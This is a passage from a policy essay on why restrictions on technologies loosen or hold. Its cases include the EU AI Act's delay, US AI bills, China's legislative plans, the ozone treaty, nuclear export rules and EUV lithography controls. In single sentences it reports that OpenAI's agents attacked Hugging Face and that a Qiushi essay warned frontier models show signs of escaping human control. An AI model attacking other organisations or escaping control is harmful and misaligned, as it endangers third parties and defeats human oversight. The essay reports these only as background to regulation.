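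The amendment also permanently loosened some duties. It left AI in machinery mainly to the machinery rules, which the Commission must update to match. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component and extended small companies' privileges to somewhat larger ones. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original Act required them to ensure it.

But the rest of the Act went ahead. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to read the amendment as a broad pause.

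### Rivals or missing standards

On July 3, 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". They warned that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's position in the global AI race, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson told journalists the next day, "There is no pause", and pointed to the deadlines in the law. On November 19, the Commission proposed a delay.

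That September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's plans, made the best-known case for a pause. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he said that competitors in the United States and China were far less constrained. He wanted to halt the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. He noted that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three.

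Those numbers have little to do with the high-risk duties, which govern what companies use AI for. A separate chapter of the Act covers large models, and the amendment left that chapter's main duties in place. The gap also opened before any high-risk duty applied, so the high-risk duties could have contributed to it only by discouraging companies in advance.

The wider argument has a similar weakness. The Act covers anyone who sells in the EU, so an American company selling hiring software there has the same duties as a German one. In the break-even model, s is close to zero, because European customers can't lawfully get the product from a supplier outside the rule. European companies could still lose out, since they tend to sell more at home and have fewer foreign sales to spread the cost over. European factories and hospitals might also get new tools later than American ones. But Citizen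 Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* reports that Alphabet and Meta also wanted a delay, which suggests that they didn't expect the Act to hurt mainly their European rivals.

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The Act describes the duties in general terms, and the standards give specific steps for meeting them. Companies can presume they comply if they follow an officially recognised standard, but without one they have to guess what a regulator will accept.

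In May 2023, the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the documents by April 2025. They missed that date and then a second one in August, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Many national governments were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the duties. In the amendment's preamble, legislators give these delays as the reason for the new dates. They mention competitiveness when discussing standards for products covered by several laws.

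Elsewhere, officials separated the two reasons less carefully. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the amendment as part of a plan to boost competitiveness, then said the new dates would help get standards ready in time. When the member governments gave their final approval, they described it in a statement as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

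Both explanations are partly right. The standards were missing, and some delay would have been hard to avoid even if Europe had no rivals. But late standards don't explain the permanent changes, such as the relief for mid-sized companies. They don't fully explain the timing either, because the standards bodies had already missed their first deadline when the Commission ruled out a pause. Business pressure and the fear of falling behind probably turned a technical problem into a wider loosening of the rules.

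The method of delay also changed during the negotiations. The Commission had wanted the duties to start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Legislators made those latest dates the fixed start dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Companies therefore get the full delay even if the standards are ready early, but nobody can gain time by writing the standards slowly unless legislators change the law again.

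They may come under pressure to do so. By October 2026, a little over 13 months before the new date for high-risk uses, only one of the standards had appeared.

Critics of the delay accused the EU of giving in to large technology companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps*. Others had warned in 2025 that it would damage the EU's credibility as a regulator. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the EU from the opposite side, arguing that the Act regulates too much and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so Brussels has "only bought (itself) more time". She is right that the core duties survive on paper. Postponing them doesn't fix any flaws in their design, and it makes the public wait longer for any benefit they bring.

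### Why the same law banned nudification apps

Nudification apps turn photographs of real people into realistic nude images. The amendment bans AI systems that make such images without the person's consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

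The victims of these apps were already known, whereas no one could say that delaying the high-risk duties would hurt them personally. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which users had asked to undress people in photographs. The European Parliament made the ban a priority and backed it in March 2026, and it applied less than nine months later. The high-risk duties will apply more than six years after the Commission first proposed them in 2021.

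The ban also places little burden on most companies, because they can still sell a general image generator if it has reasonable safeguards against this use. Few executives would want to argue in public that Europe must keep up with foreign nudification apps, and a competitor's app abroad doesn't make the harm to a victim in Europe more acceptable.

Combining the ban with the delay probably made the delay easier to vote for. The two members of parliament who led the negotiations described the law differently in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, stressed that the Act's structure remained and said he was proud of the ban. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, up from 23 in the March vote on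 its opening position.

It is too early to say whether the ban works. The day after it began to apply, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A site run from outside the EU may ignore the ban, so the difficulty of enforcing it is a bigger threat to the ban than lobbying.

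### An American order that lasted under fifteen months

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

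Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed a replacement that aimed to preserve American "dominance" in AI, so rivalry was part of the justification. But politics unrelated to that rivalry seems to explain the revocation better. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders at once, on subjects from climate to immigration, and the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the AI order. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which alarmed many American officials, on the day of the revocation, too late to have caused it.

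### California, New York and the threat to leave

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave for other states and arguing that federal rules would better protect America's lead over other countries.

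The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that moving wouldn't help, because the bill covered companies that did business in California wherever they were based. This was a good answer, since few AI companies could give up a market that size. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He noted how many leading AI companies California had, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and could miss dangerous smaller ones.

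A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. It requires reports and plans from developers, makes them report serious incidents, and protects employees who reveal dangers. Its opponents complained less about companies leaving than about a "patchwork" of different state rules.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors, attacked one of the act's sponsors and argued that such state laws would help China. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after winning changes that lowered its fines and brought it closer to California's law. These changes weakened the argument that companies face a patchwork of state laws, since a company that complies with one of the two laws now meets many of the other's requirements. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, which gives opponents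 a year to attack its duties before anyone has to follow them.

Elsewhere, a start date did slip. In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed its law on high-risk AI from February to June 2026.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress could free companies from all state AI laws at once by passing a law that overrides them. Supporters of such a law have repeatedly argued that the United States can't beat China while its companies follow fifty sets of rules.

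| Attempt | What it would do to state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Block most of them for ten years | The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Sue states and threaten some of their federal funding | An order can't repeal a state law by itself |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Block laws on AI development for three years | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
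| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Set uniform national standards | The December revision doesn't override stronger state laws |

The 2025 budget provision would have blocked state AI laws without offering anything in return. The June 2026 draft bill, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combined a block on state laws with twice-yearly audits of the leading AI developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

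Obernolte and Trahan tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte saying it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". The bill's summary warned of a patchwork of state rules.

A patchwork of state AI laws raises costs mostly for small companies, and the California and New York laws are aimed at large developers. It also isn't obvious why China would gain much, since Chinese companies that sell in those states must follow the same laws. Attempts to override state laws have so far failed mainly because governors and state legislators of both parties defend them. These officials dislike losing power to Washington and are as organised as the companies.

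### Three federal bills

By September 2026 the mood in Congress had changed, partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

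*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
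| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. They also write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. So less than two years after revoking a reporting requirement in 2025, Trump was overseeing something close to a licensing system. American companies still had Chinese competitors in 2026, so rivalry alone can't determine whether restrictions loosen, and a stronger sense of danger can outweigh it.

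The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with a Republican backer, Maloy. It is also exposed to the problem that weakened the EU's law, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Companies could spend that time, slightly longer than the EU's 16-month delay, asking Congress to postpone or narrow them. At least the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders stopping a dangerous model would begin almost immediately, before lobbying could weaken it.

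All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will control the new Congress, which may help the bills pass, but Trump can veto them.

### China's plan to legislate

On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control. People who oppose American AI rules often assume instead that China will not restrict its own companies.

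Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to assess the security of public chatbots and register them with the government before offering them, so the claim that China doesn't regulate AI was false even before the November plan. But those rules are mostly about political content, and a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects can still help with a cyberattack. The November plan is more relevant because it is about safety.

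China's cabinet included a draft AI law in its work plans for 2023 and 2024, but no draft had reached the legislature by the end of 2025. Chinese officials can postpone duties for the same reason as European officials, and they have a strong motive to do so while Chinese companies are behind their competitors.

The announcement therefore undermines the claim that China will never regulate AI, but it leaves open whether Chinese rules will restrain China's best laboratories as much as American rules would restrain America's. In an assurance game, a developer's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to show restraint. An announcement should raise that estimate somewhat, but a published law with inspections that foreigners could observe would raise it much more.

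## Restrictions that lasted under the same pressure

Most of the restrictions described so far loosened, and companies lobbied against most of them. But companies also lobby against restrictions that last, so studying only the ones that loosened can't show whether lobbying caused them to loosen.

Suppose a researcher follows 40 restrictions until half of them have loosened (the numbers are invented):

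| | Among the 20 that loosened | Among the 20 that lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies lobbied against it | 20 | 19 |
| The target had another supplier | 15 | 5 |

Whether the target had another supplier made a large difference, since 75% of restrictions loosened when it did and 25% when it didn't. The second column shows that lobbying made hardly any difference. If the researcher looked only at the first column, they would blame lobbying, because it came before every failure.

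The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, sets targets and timetables, and it works. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also set targets and timetables, for cutting greenhouse gases, but Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that it would have no discernible effect on the climate. Since both treaties have targets and timetables, these would not explain the difference.

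Three restrictions faced commercial rivalry and largely held: the Montreal Protocol, the rules on nuclear exports, and the refusal to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. (The embargo on American satellites for China also outlasted the controls around it.) Studying only the restrictions that held would also be misleading, so their features are informative only when compared with those of the restrictions that failed.

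### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and air conditioners, destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Many countries had chemical industries that could make CFCs, so a country outside the treaty could have taken over the production that members gave up.

The treaty closed that route in two ways. It limited each member's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as its production, so a member couldn't shut its factories and import instead. *Article 4*, on the Ozone Secretariat's website, also required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting January 1, 1990.

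The trade ban changes what a country gains by joining. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 101 identical countries each trade with the other 100, and that trade in the covered goods is worth 1 point per partner. Giving up CFCs costs a country 30 points. A country that joins loses this trade with outsiders, while one that stays out loses it with members, so a country does better by joining once more than 65 of its partners have. If richer countries cover 20 of the 30 points, the threshold falls to 55. This leaves out the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, most of which a country gets whether it joins or not. Without the ban, every country would prefer to let the others act, but the ban turns the choice into an assurance game, in which each new member gives the rest more reason to join.

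India, for example, resisted the treaty at first, then joined in 1992 as its export market shrank and richer countries promised to pay, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

Barrett stresses that members never had to carry out the threat. It was believable because banning the imports would also protect a member from production moving abroad. Kyoto's penalty was much weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could insist on a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part.

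Rich countries paid much of the cost of restraint. By July 2007 they had put $2.27 billion into a fund that covers poorer countries' costs. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The CFC makers lost less than they might have, because they were also best placed to make the substitutes.

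The worst known violation involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Production for such uses should have ended in 2010, but the world emitted over 14,000 US tons more of the gas each year in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012, a rise of 25%. MIT News reports that scientists traced at least half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used computer models of the wind and air samples taken about once an hour by automatic stations in Japan and South Korea.

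Other members demanded action, and China announced new inspections. NOAA (2021) reported that global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes a year. The timing of the drop suggests that exposure worked. No country left the treaty over the affair.

Some gaps remain. Factories can still legally make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* infers from air measurements that some of this production goes unreported. At the November 2026 meeting, members also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is more abundant in the air than countries' reports imply. They could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

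### Nuclear supply rules

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive. It had made the plutonium in a Canadian reactor using American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Suppliers were competing for reactor sales at the time, and each could point to another that would sell on easier terms.

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 required inspections of exported nuclear equipment, but it did not clearly cover technical knowledge. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign it. Declassified American documents in the Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976* show officials worrying in 1974 that other suppliers would ignore any rules that France undercut. Early in 1975 they learned of a West German sale of nuclear technology to Brazil with loose safeguards, which made an agreement among suppliers more urgent.

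Seven countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group that year: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, they made up nearly all the states with the technology and industry to build nuclear weapons from scratch. If all seven refused to sell, a buyer had almost no other supplier.

Secretary of State Henry Kissinger won France over by promising that the group would decide by consensus and leave existing contracts alone. These concessions led to weak rules. Canada wanted "full-scope safeguards", which would require a buyer to open all its nuclear facilities, not only imported ones, to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but France refused. The guidelines of November 1975 required safeguards on listed exports and "restraint" in selling technology for enriching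 uranium or extracting plutonium, the two routes to a bomb.

Exporters lost sales because of this restraint, and nobody compensated them. But they could still sell reactors to buyers who accepted inspections, so they lost much less than they would have under a total ban. They also had selfish reasons to join. American officials expected France to dislike the spread of nuclear weapons because it would lower France's standing. France also depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium.

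To detect cheating by buyers, IAEA inspectors checked whether they were diverting material. To detect cheating by sellers, suppliers learned of one another's deals through consultations, diplomacy and intelligence. The list left out dual-use goods, which was a serious gap. In 1978–79 British officials discovered that the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was trying to buy electrical inverters, which can run enrichment machines.

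Disagreements among members nearly ended the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When the Carter administration pressed for full-scope safeguards again in 1977, France talked of withdrawing, and in 1978 the group stopped meeting. Members agreed on tougher controls only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's weapons programme had got, and they then adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. The group now has 48 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, but its rules are still voluntary.

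The largest loosening came on September 6, 2008, when the group exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. India had never signed the 1968 treaty and kept part of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors, so the requirement had barred it from most nuclear trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) judged approval in some respects inevitable, because the United States, France and Russia all expected to benefit and smaller countries could not object for long. The group's 45 members at the time could not even agree publicly that exports should stop automatically if India tested another weapon.

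The exemption helped all the large exporters at once, so competition between suppliers was not the main cause. There had also been earlier exceptions. Russia and China had kept honouring old contracts with India and Pakistan, and Russia had sold India fuel on safety grounds, as NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes. Still, the exemption covered only one country, and the general rule survived.

### Chipmaking machines from one company

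Since 2019, the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept the Dutch company ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China. Lithography machines print a chip's pattern onto silicon with light, and EUV machines are the most advanced kind because their light's very short wavelength allows finer lines. Only ASML makes them commercially. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each machine contains over 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

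In the break-even model, the share of the machines that China can get elsewhere is zero. The share is higher for chips, because a factory can make fairly fine lines with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by printing the same layer several times, although this is slower and ruins more chips.

ASML bears the direct cost in lost Chinese sales. It can sell EUV machines to chipmakers elsewhere and has sold China many DUV machines, although *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes China's access to DUV machines as tightening too.

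Cheating would be hard to hide because an EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs constant attention from its maker, which knows where it delivered each one. When a rumour spread in June 2026 that China had obtained an ASML machine, people in the industry ridiculed it.

No known event has come close to ending the restriction, and the main threat to it is that China will build its own machine. In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source, which it says has 90% Chinese-made components and could reach the market in three to five years. The prototype produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, whereas ASML's first machines for mass production used about 250. A weaker source prints fewer chips an hour. A complete machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors and parts that move silicon very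 precisely.

Experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China's announcements of progress may be meant partly to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless. American exporters used to make the same argument about foreign suppliers, and China, as the target of the restrictions, has just as much reason to exaggerate.

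Low and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, use ASML's history to suggest that China will produce EUV machines at commercial scale in the late 2030s, and immersion DUV machines, the generation before EUV, in the mid-2030s. Five weeks later, Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported that China had begun producing immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. The forecast could still be right, because a few machines are not commercial scale, but the report is a reason to take earlier dates seriously. One company's history is also weak evidence, especially when followers can copy the methods that worked.

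### When inspectors learn too much

Rivals often fail to agree on limits that would leave both better off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) traces this to monitoring. A country will cheat on an arms agreement unless it expects to be caught, so the agreement needs enough monitoring to detect cheating. But inspectors who search a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. If there is too much monitoring, the country doing it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible when detecting cheating requires that much monitoring.

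The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitors detect a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. Let S be the most that the other side could offer as a reward for compliance, G the gain from success and k the cost of the programme. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating doesn't pay if

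[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss of the reward, which ends when either monitors find the programme or its success reveals it. With the invented values S = 30, G = 100 and k = 2, monitors need a 19% chance of detecting the programme in each period if λ is 0.1, but a 50% chance if λ is 0.2. If inspectors could reach 50% only by exposing too many military secrets, the two countries could limit the slower programme but not the faster one.

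Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could count without permission.

The Montreal Protocol supports the theory. Scientists detected the CFC-11 violation in China from Japan and South Korea, so China never had to let foreigners inspect its factories. Countries did fail to agree on new monitoring stations. The issues included data-sharing, financing and liability, and the meeting's summary doesn't show which of them blocked a decision. If data-sharing did, the failure may be a milder form of resistance to outside inspection.

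Nuclear rules partly fit this explanation. Coe and Vaynman point out that plants for making bomb material are usually large, few and slow, whereas a country could turn the material into weapons at many small sites. Inspecting the plants therefore exposes less than inspecting those sites would. That helps explain why many buyers accepted inspections of civilian facilities, while India kept other facilities closed. It doesn't explain the quarrels among the suppliers, since nobody was asking to inspect French bases. French diplomats feared being isolated and appearing to join a cartel.

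The theory explains little about the restriction on selling lithography machines to China, because China never agreed to it and the Dutch government can enforce it without inspecting Chinese factories. At most, the case shows that a restriction on sales can avoid the monitoring problem if the seller can account for every machine.

### When members gain by keeping the rule

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), Barrett argues that a treaty must "restructure the underlying game" so that countries gain by joining it and by keeping to it. He adds in a 2008 article that the treaty must also require a large change in behaviour, because a treaty that requires nothing can easily get everyone to join and comply.

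The Montreal Protocol meets all three conditions, but Barrett developed his account partly from that treaty, so the other cases are a better test. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group faced no penalty for undercutting each other. The group held together while its members cared more about limiting the number of nuclear-armed states than about lost sales, and even the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on that basis. When the largest suppliers came to care more about trade with India, the group relaxed its rule. Barrett's account predicts this, but it is easy to say afterwards that a rule failed because members no longer gained from it. The case would be stronger evidence if someone had measured those gains beforehand.

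The lithography control fits this pattern only if the gains include security and avoiding American pressure. The Netherlands gives up export income and gets no payment in return. But ASML depends on American parts, including the light sources it makes in California, so defying Washington could cost the company far more than it loses in Chinese EUV sales. Ending the control would also take the consent of both governments, while the United States can end its AI chip rules alone.

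### Luck and low stakes

Barrett concedes that conditions for protecting the ozone layer were "unusually favourable". Ozone loss harmed every country, the damage was large compared with the cost of replacing CFCs, and the companies that made CFCs could sell the substitutes. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* goes further, noting that the benefits were enough to justify some influential states acting alone. If so, the treaty may have achieved less than its reputation suggests.

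Some economists have concluded that the Montreal Protocol only committed countries to what they would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion. That India delayed and then joined also suggests that trade and payments mattered, at least for countries with a weaker case for acting alone. The most plausible reading is that an agreement was cheap because of luck, but that its design brought in countries that would otherwise have stayed out.

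The amounts of money were also small. By 2007 the ozone fund had collected less than $2.5 billion, compared with the $50 billion that Nvidia saw in the Chinese market.

Low commercial value explains more of why the nuclear rules lasted. Suppliers held back most on selling enrichment and plutonium extraction technology, which few customers wanted, and they kept competing for reactor orders. Where a rule shut out a large customer altogether, as happened with India, the suppliers eventually loosened it.

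Luck matters most in lithography, where no official planned for a single company in an allied country to spend decades developing a machine that nobody else could make. The etching control ended once Chinese firms could build the machines it covered, which has not yet happened with EUV.

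## Design features that make restrictions last or fail

In the three cases where restrictions largely held, buyers who were refused had almost no one else to buy from. The table lists this and other features that could explain why some restrictions lasted longer than others.

| Restriction | Other suppliers | What it measures | Who can loosen it | Breadth | Who bears the cost | Can others check compliance? | Outcome |
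|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching machines for China | Yes, in China | Machine features | US officials, with allies' consent | One type of machine | Equipment makers | Mostly | Ended in 2016 |
| Encryption exports | Yes, and growing | Key length | President | Most foreign buyers | Software companies | Barely | Mostly ended in 2000 |
| Fast computers | Few, but buyers could build clusters | Speed | President | About 50 countries | Computer makers | Single machines only | Limit rose repeatedly |
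| Satellites for friendly countries | Yes, in Europe | Any listed part | Congress | Every foreign buyer | Satellite and parts makers | Mostly | Eased in 2014 |
| Satellites for China | Some | Destination | Congress | China and a few others | Satellite and parts makers | Mostly | Still in force |
| Satellite pictures | Varies by type | What foreigners sell | NOAA, by a set formula | All American operators | Imaging companies | Yes | Loosens as rivals improve |
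| Pathogen research | Foreign and private laboratories | Likely consequences | White House | Federally funded work | Scientists | Partly, through audits | Loosened, then tightened |
| AI chips for China | Some, mainly Huawei | Chip performance | President | Mainly China | Nvidia and AMD | Not after the sale | Reversed repeatedly |
| EU high-risk AI duties | Almost none inside the EU | How customers use the system | EU legislators | Everyone selling in the EU | AI companies | Not yet | Postponed |
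| AI companies' safety policies | Rival developers | Dangerous abilities | The company | One company | The company | Barely | Some weakened |
| CFCs | Few, after the trade ban | Tonnes | Members together | Nearly every country | Makers and users, with aid for poorer countries | Yes, from air samples | Lasted |
| Nuclear exports | Few | Listed equipment | Members, by consensus | Buyers that refuse inspections | Exporters | Mostly | Lasted, except for India |
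| EUV machines for China | None | Type of machine | Dutch government, under US pressure | One machine, one country | ASML | Yes | Lasted |

These cases are too few and too different for statistical analysis, and some of the cells are judgement calls. It is more useful to look for the case that fits each apparent pattern worst.

### Suppliers who hold back together

Restrictions last longer when all suppliers impose them than when only one does. This is the best-supported pattern in the table. The likely reasons are that the target can't buy the product elsewhere and no exporter can complain of losing sales to a rival.

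A restriction can fail even when every major supplier has agreed to it. All the major nuclear exporters belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2008, and the group still exempted India from its export restrictions. Shared restraint removes suppliers' fear of losing a customer to a competitor, but they may all want to sell to that customer, in which case they can agree to drop the restriction.

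Pathogen research is an exception to the pattern of restrictions loosening under competition, since the United States tightened its rules while foreign laboratories continued their work. Those rules partly protect Americans from accidents at home, so the pattern applies mainly to restrictions meant to keep a technology from others.

### How many parties must agree

Statutes slow reversal. Congress took fourteen years to undo its satellite law, whereas two administrations have rewritten the chip controls several times since 2022.

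The EU's high-risk duties were law, but legislators postponed them less than two years after the AI Act took effect. The Dutch control on EUV machines has lasted since 2019 without an act of Congress behind it. Whether a restriction lasts seems to depend on how many parties with different interests must consent to a change. The Commission, the member governments and a majority of the Parliament all wanted the delay. Washington and The Hague would both have to want EUV sales.

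Suppose, for illustration, that a restriction is loosened only when all the required parties agree in the same year, and that each has an even chance of agreeing in any given year, independently of the others. The restriction would last two years on average with one required party and eight with three. Requiring more parties to agree prolongs badly aimed rules as much as good ones, as satellite makers with customers in Canada discovered.

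The 2013 satellite reform kept only the ban on sales to China and a few other countries in statute. This lets officials fix mistakes in the details while the ban itself stays hard to change.

### Named destinations

Narrow bans on exports to named destinations tend to outlast broad ones. The embargo on satellite exports to China outlasted the worldwide control on satellites. Commerce stopped enforcing the worldwide AI diffusion rule after about four months, while controls on chips for China continued in some form. Exporters lose fewer sales under a narrow ban, and buyers in friendly countries have no reason to design products without American parts.

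The H200 decision shows that even a ban on a single country can loosen. China had been one of Nvidia's largest markets, whereas satellite makers gave it up easily. So the share of sales that a ban covers probably matters more than the number of countries it names.

Narrow bans also tend to grow broader. Buyers in a banned country can rent the technology through a neighbouring country or buy it from resellers there, and officials respond by adding that neighbour to the ban, as Commerce did with five more countries in November 2026. Each addition makes the ban more like the broad bans that fail.

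### Numbers, clauses and expiry dates

Numerical limits go out of date when they measure an input that keeps getting cheaper or more productive, as happened with limits on key length, computer speed and chip performance. The Montreal Protocol's numerical limits have lasted because a tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987. A given amount of computing, by contrast, produces a more capable AI model every year.

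Competitor clauses avoid this problem by tying the limit to whatever rivals offer, which makes the limit weaker but is meant to make it more predictable. NOAA's imaging rule is predictable because its benchmarks are public. OpenAI's clause is worse, because it gives up some strength and outsiders still can't predict when it will apply. A competitor clause seems worthwhile only when the trigger is public and somebody other than the beneficiary decides whether a rival has met it.

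Another remedy is to let a rule expire and negotiate it again. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) formally modeled states unsure how an agreement's gains will be divided among them. The more uncertain they are, the more they want a limited term, after which they can renegotiate using what they have learned. But if outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, members learn little from experience and renegotiation is worth less. Her case study is the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, whose members first agreed to a 25-year term and made the treaty permanent in 1995.

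Nobody knows who would gain from an AI slowdown, which under the model favours a short agreement. But a country's position in AI can also change because of a new training method or a chip shortage, so after two years it might be unable to tell whether the agreement had put it at a disadvantage, which favours a longer one.

Whether a restriction lasts also depends on what happens if nobody acts when its term ends. NOAA's temporary conditions lapse by default after the third year, which favours loosening. A rule with the same review date that continued unless officials ended it would favour restraint.

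### Evidence about what restraint costs

No outside estimate clearly stopped a loosening in the cases examined here, although independent evidence could in principle expose false alarms about foreign competition. Congress's auditors challenged the case for raising the computer limits, but the limits kept rising. Epoch AI's count of Huawei's chips came after the White House had acted on a much higher estimate.

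Evidence has had more effect where procedures required officials to wait for it. Officials had to investigate the etching petition before acting on it, and Congress required a risk assessment before it eased the satellite controls. In both cases the evidence supported loosening, so there is no evidence yet that such a procedure can stop a false alarm.

### Rules without defenders

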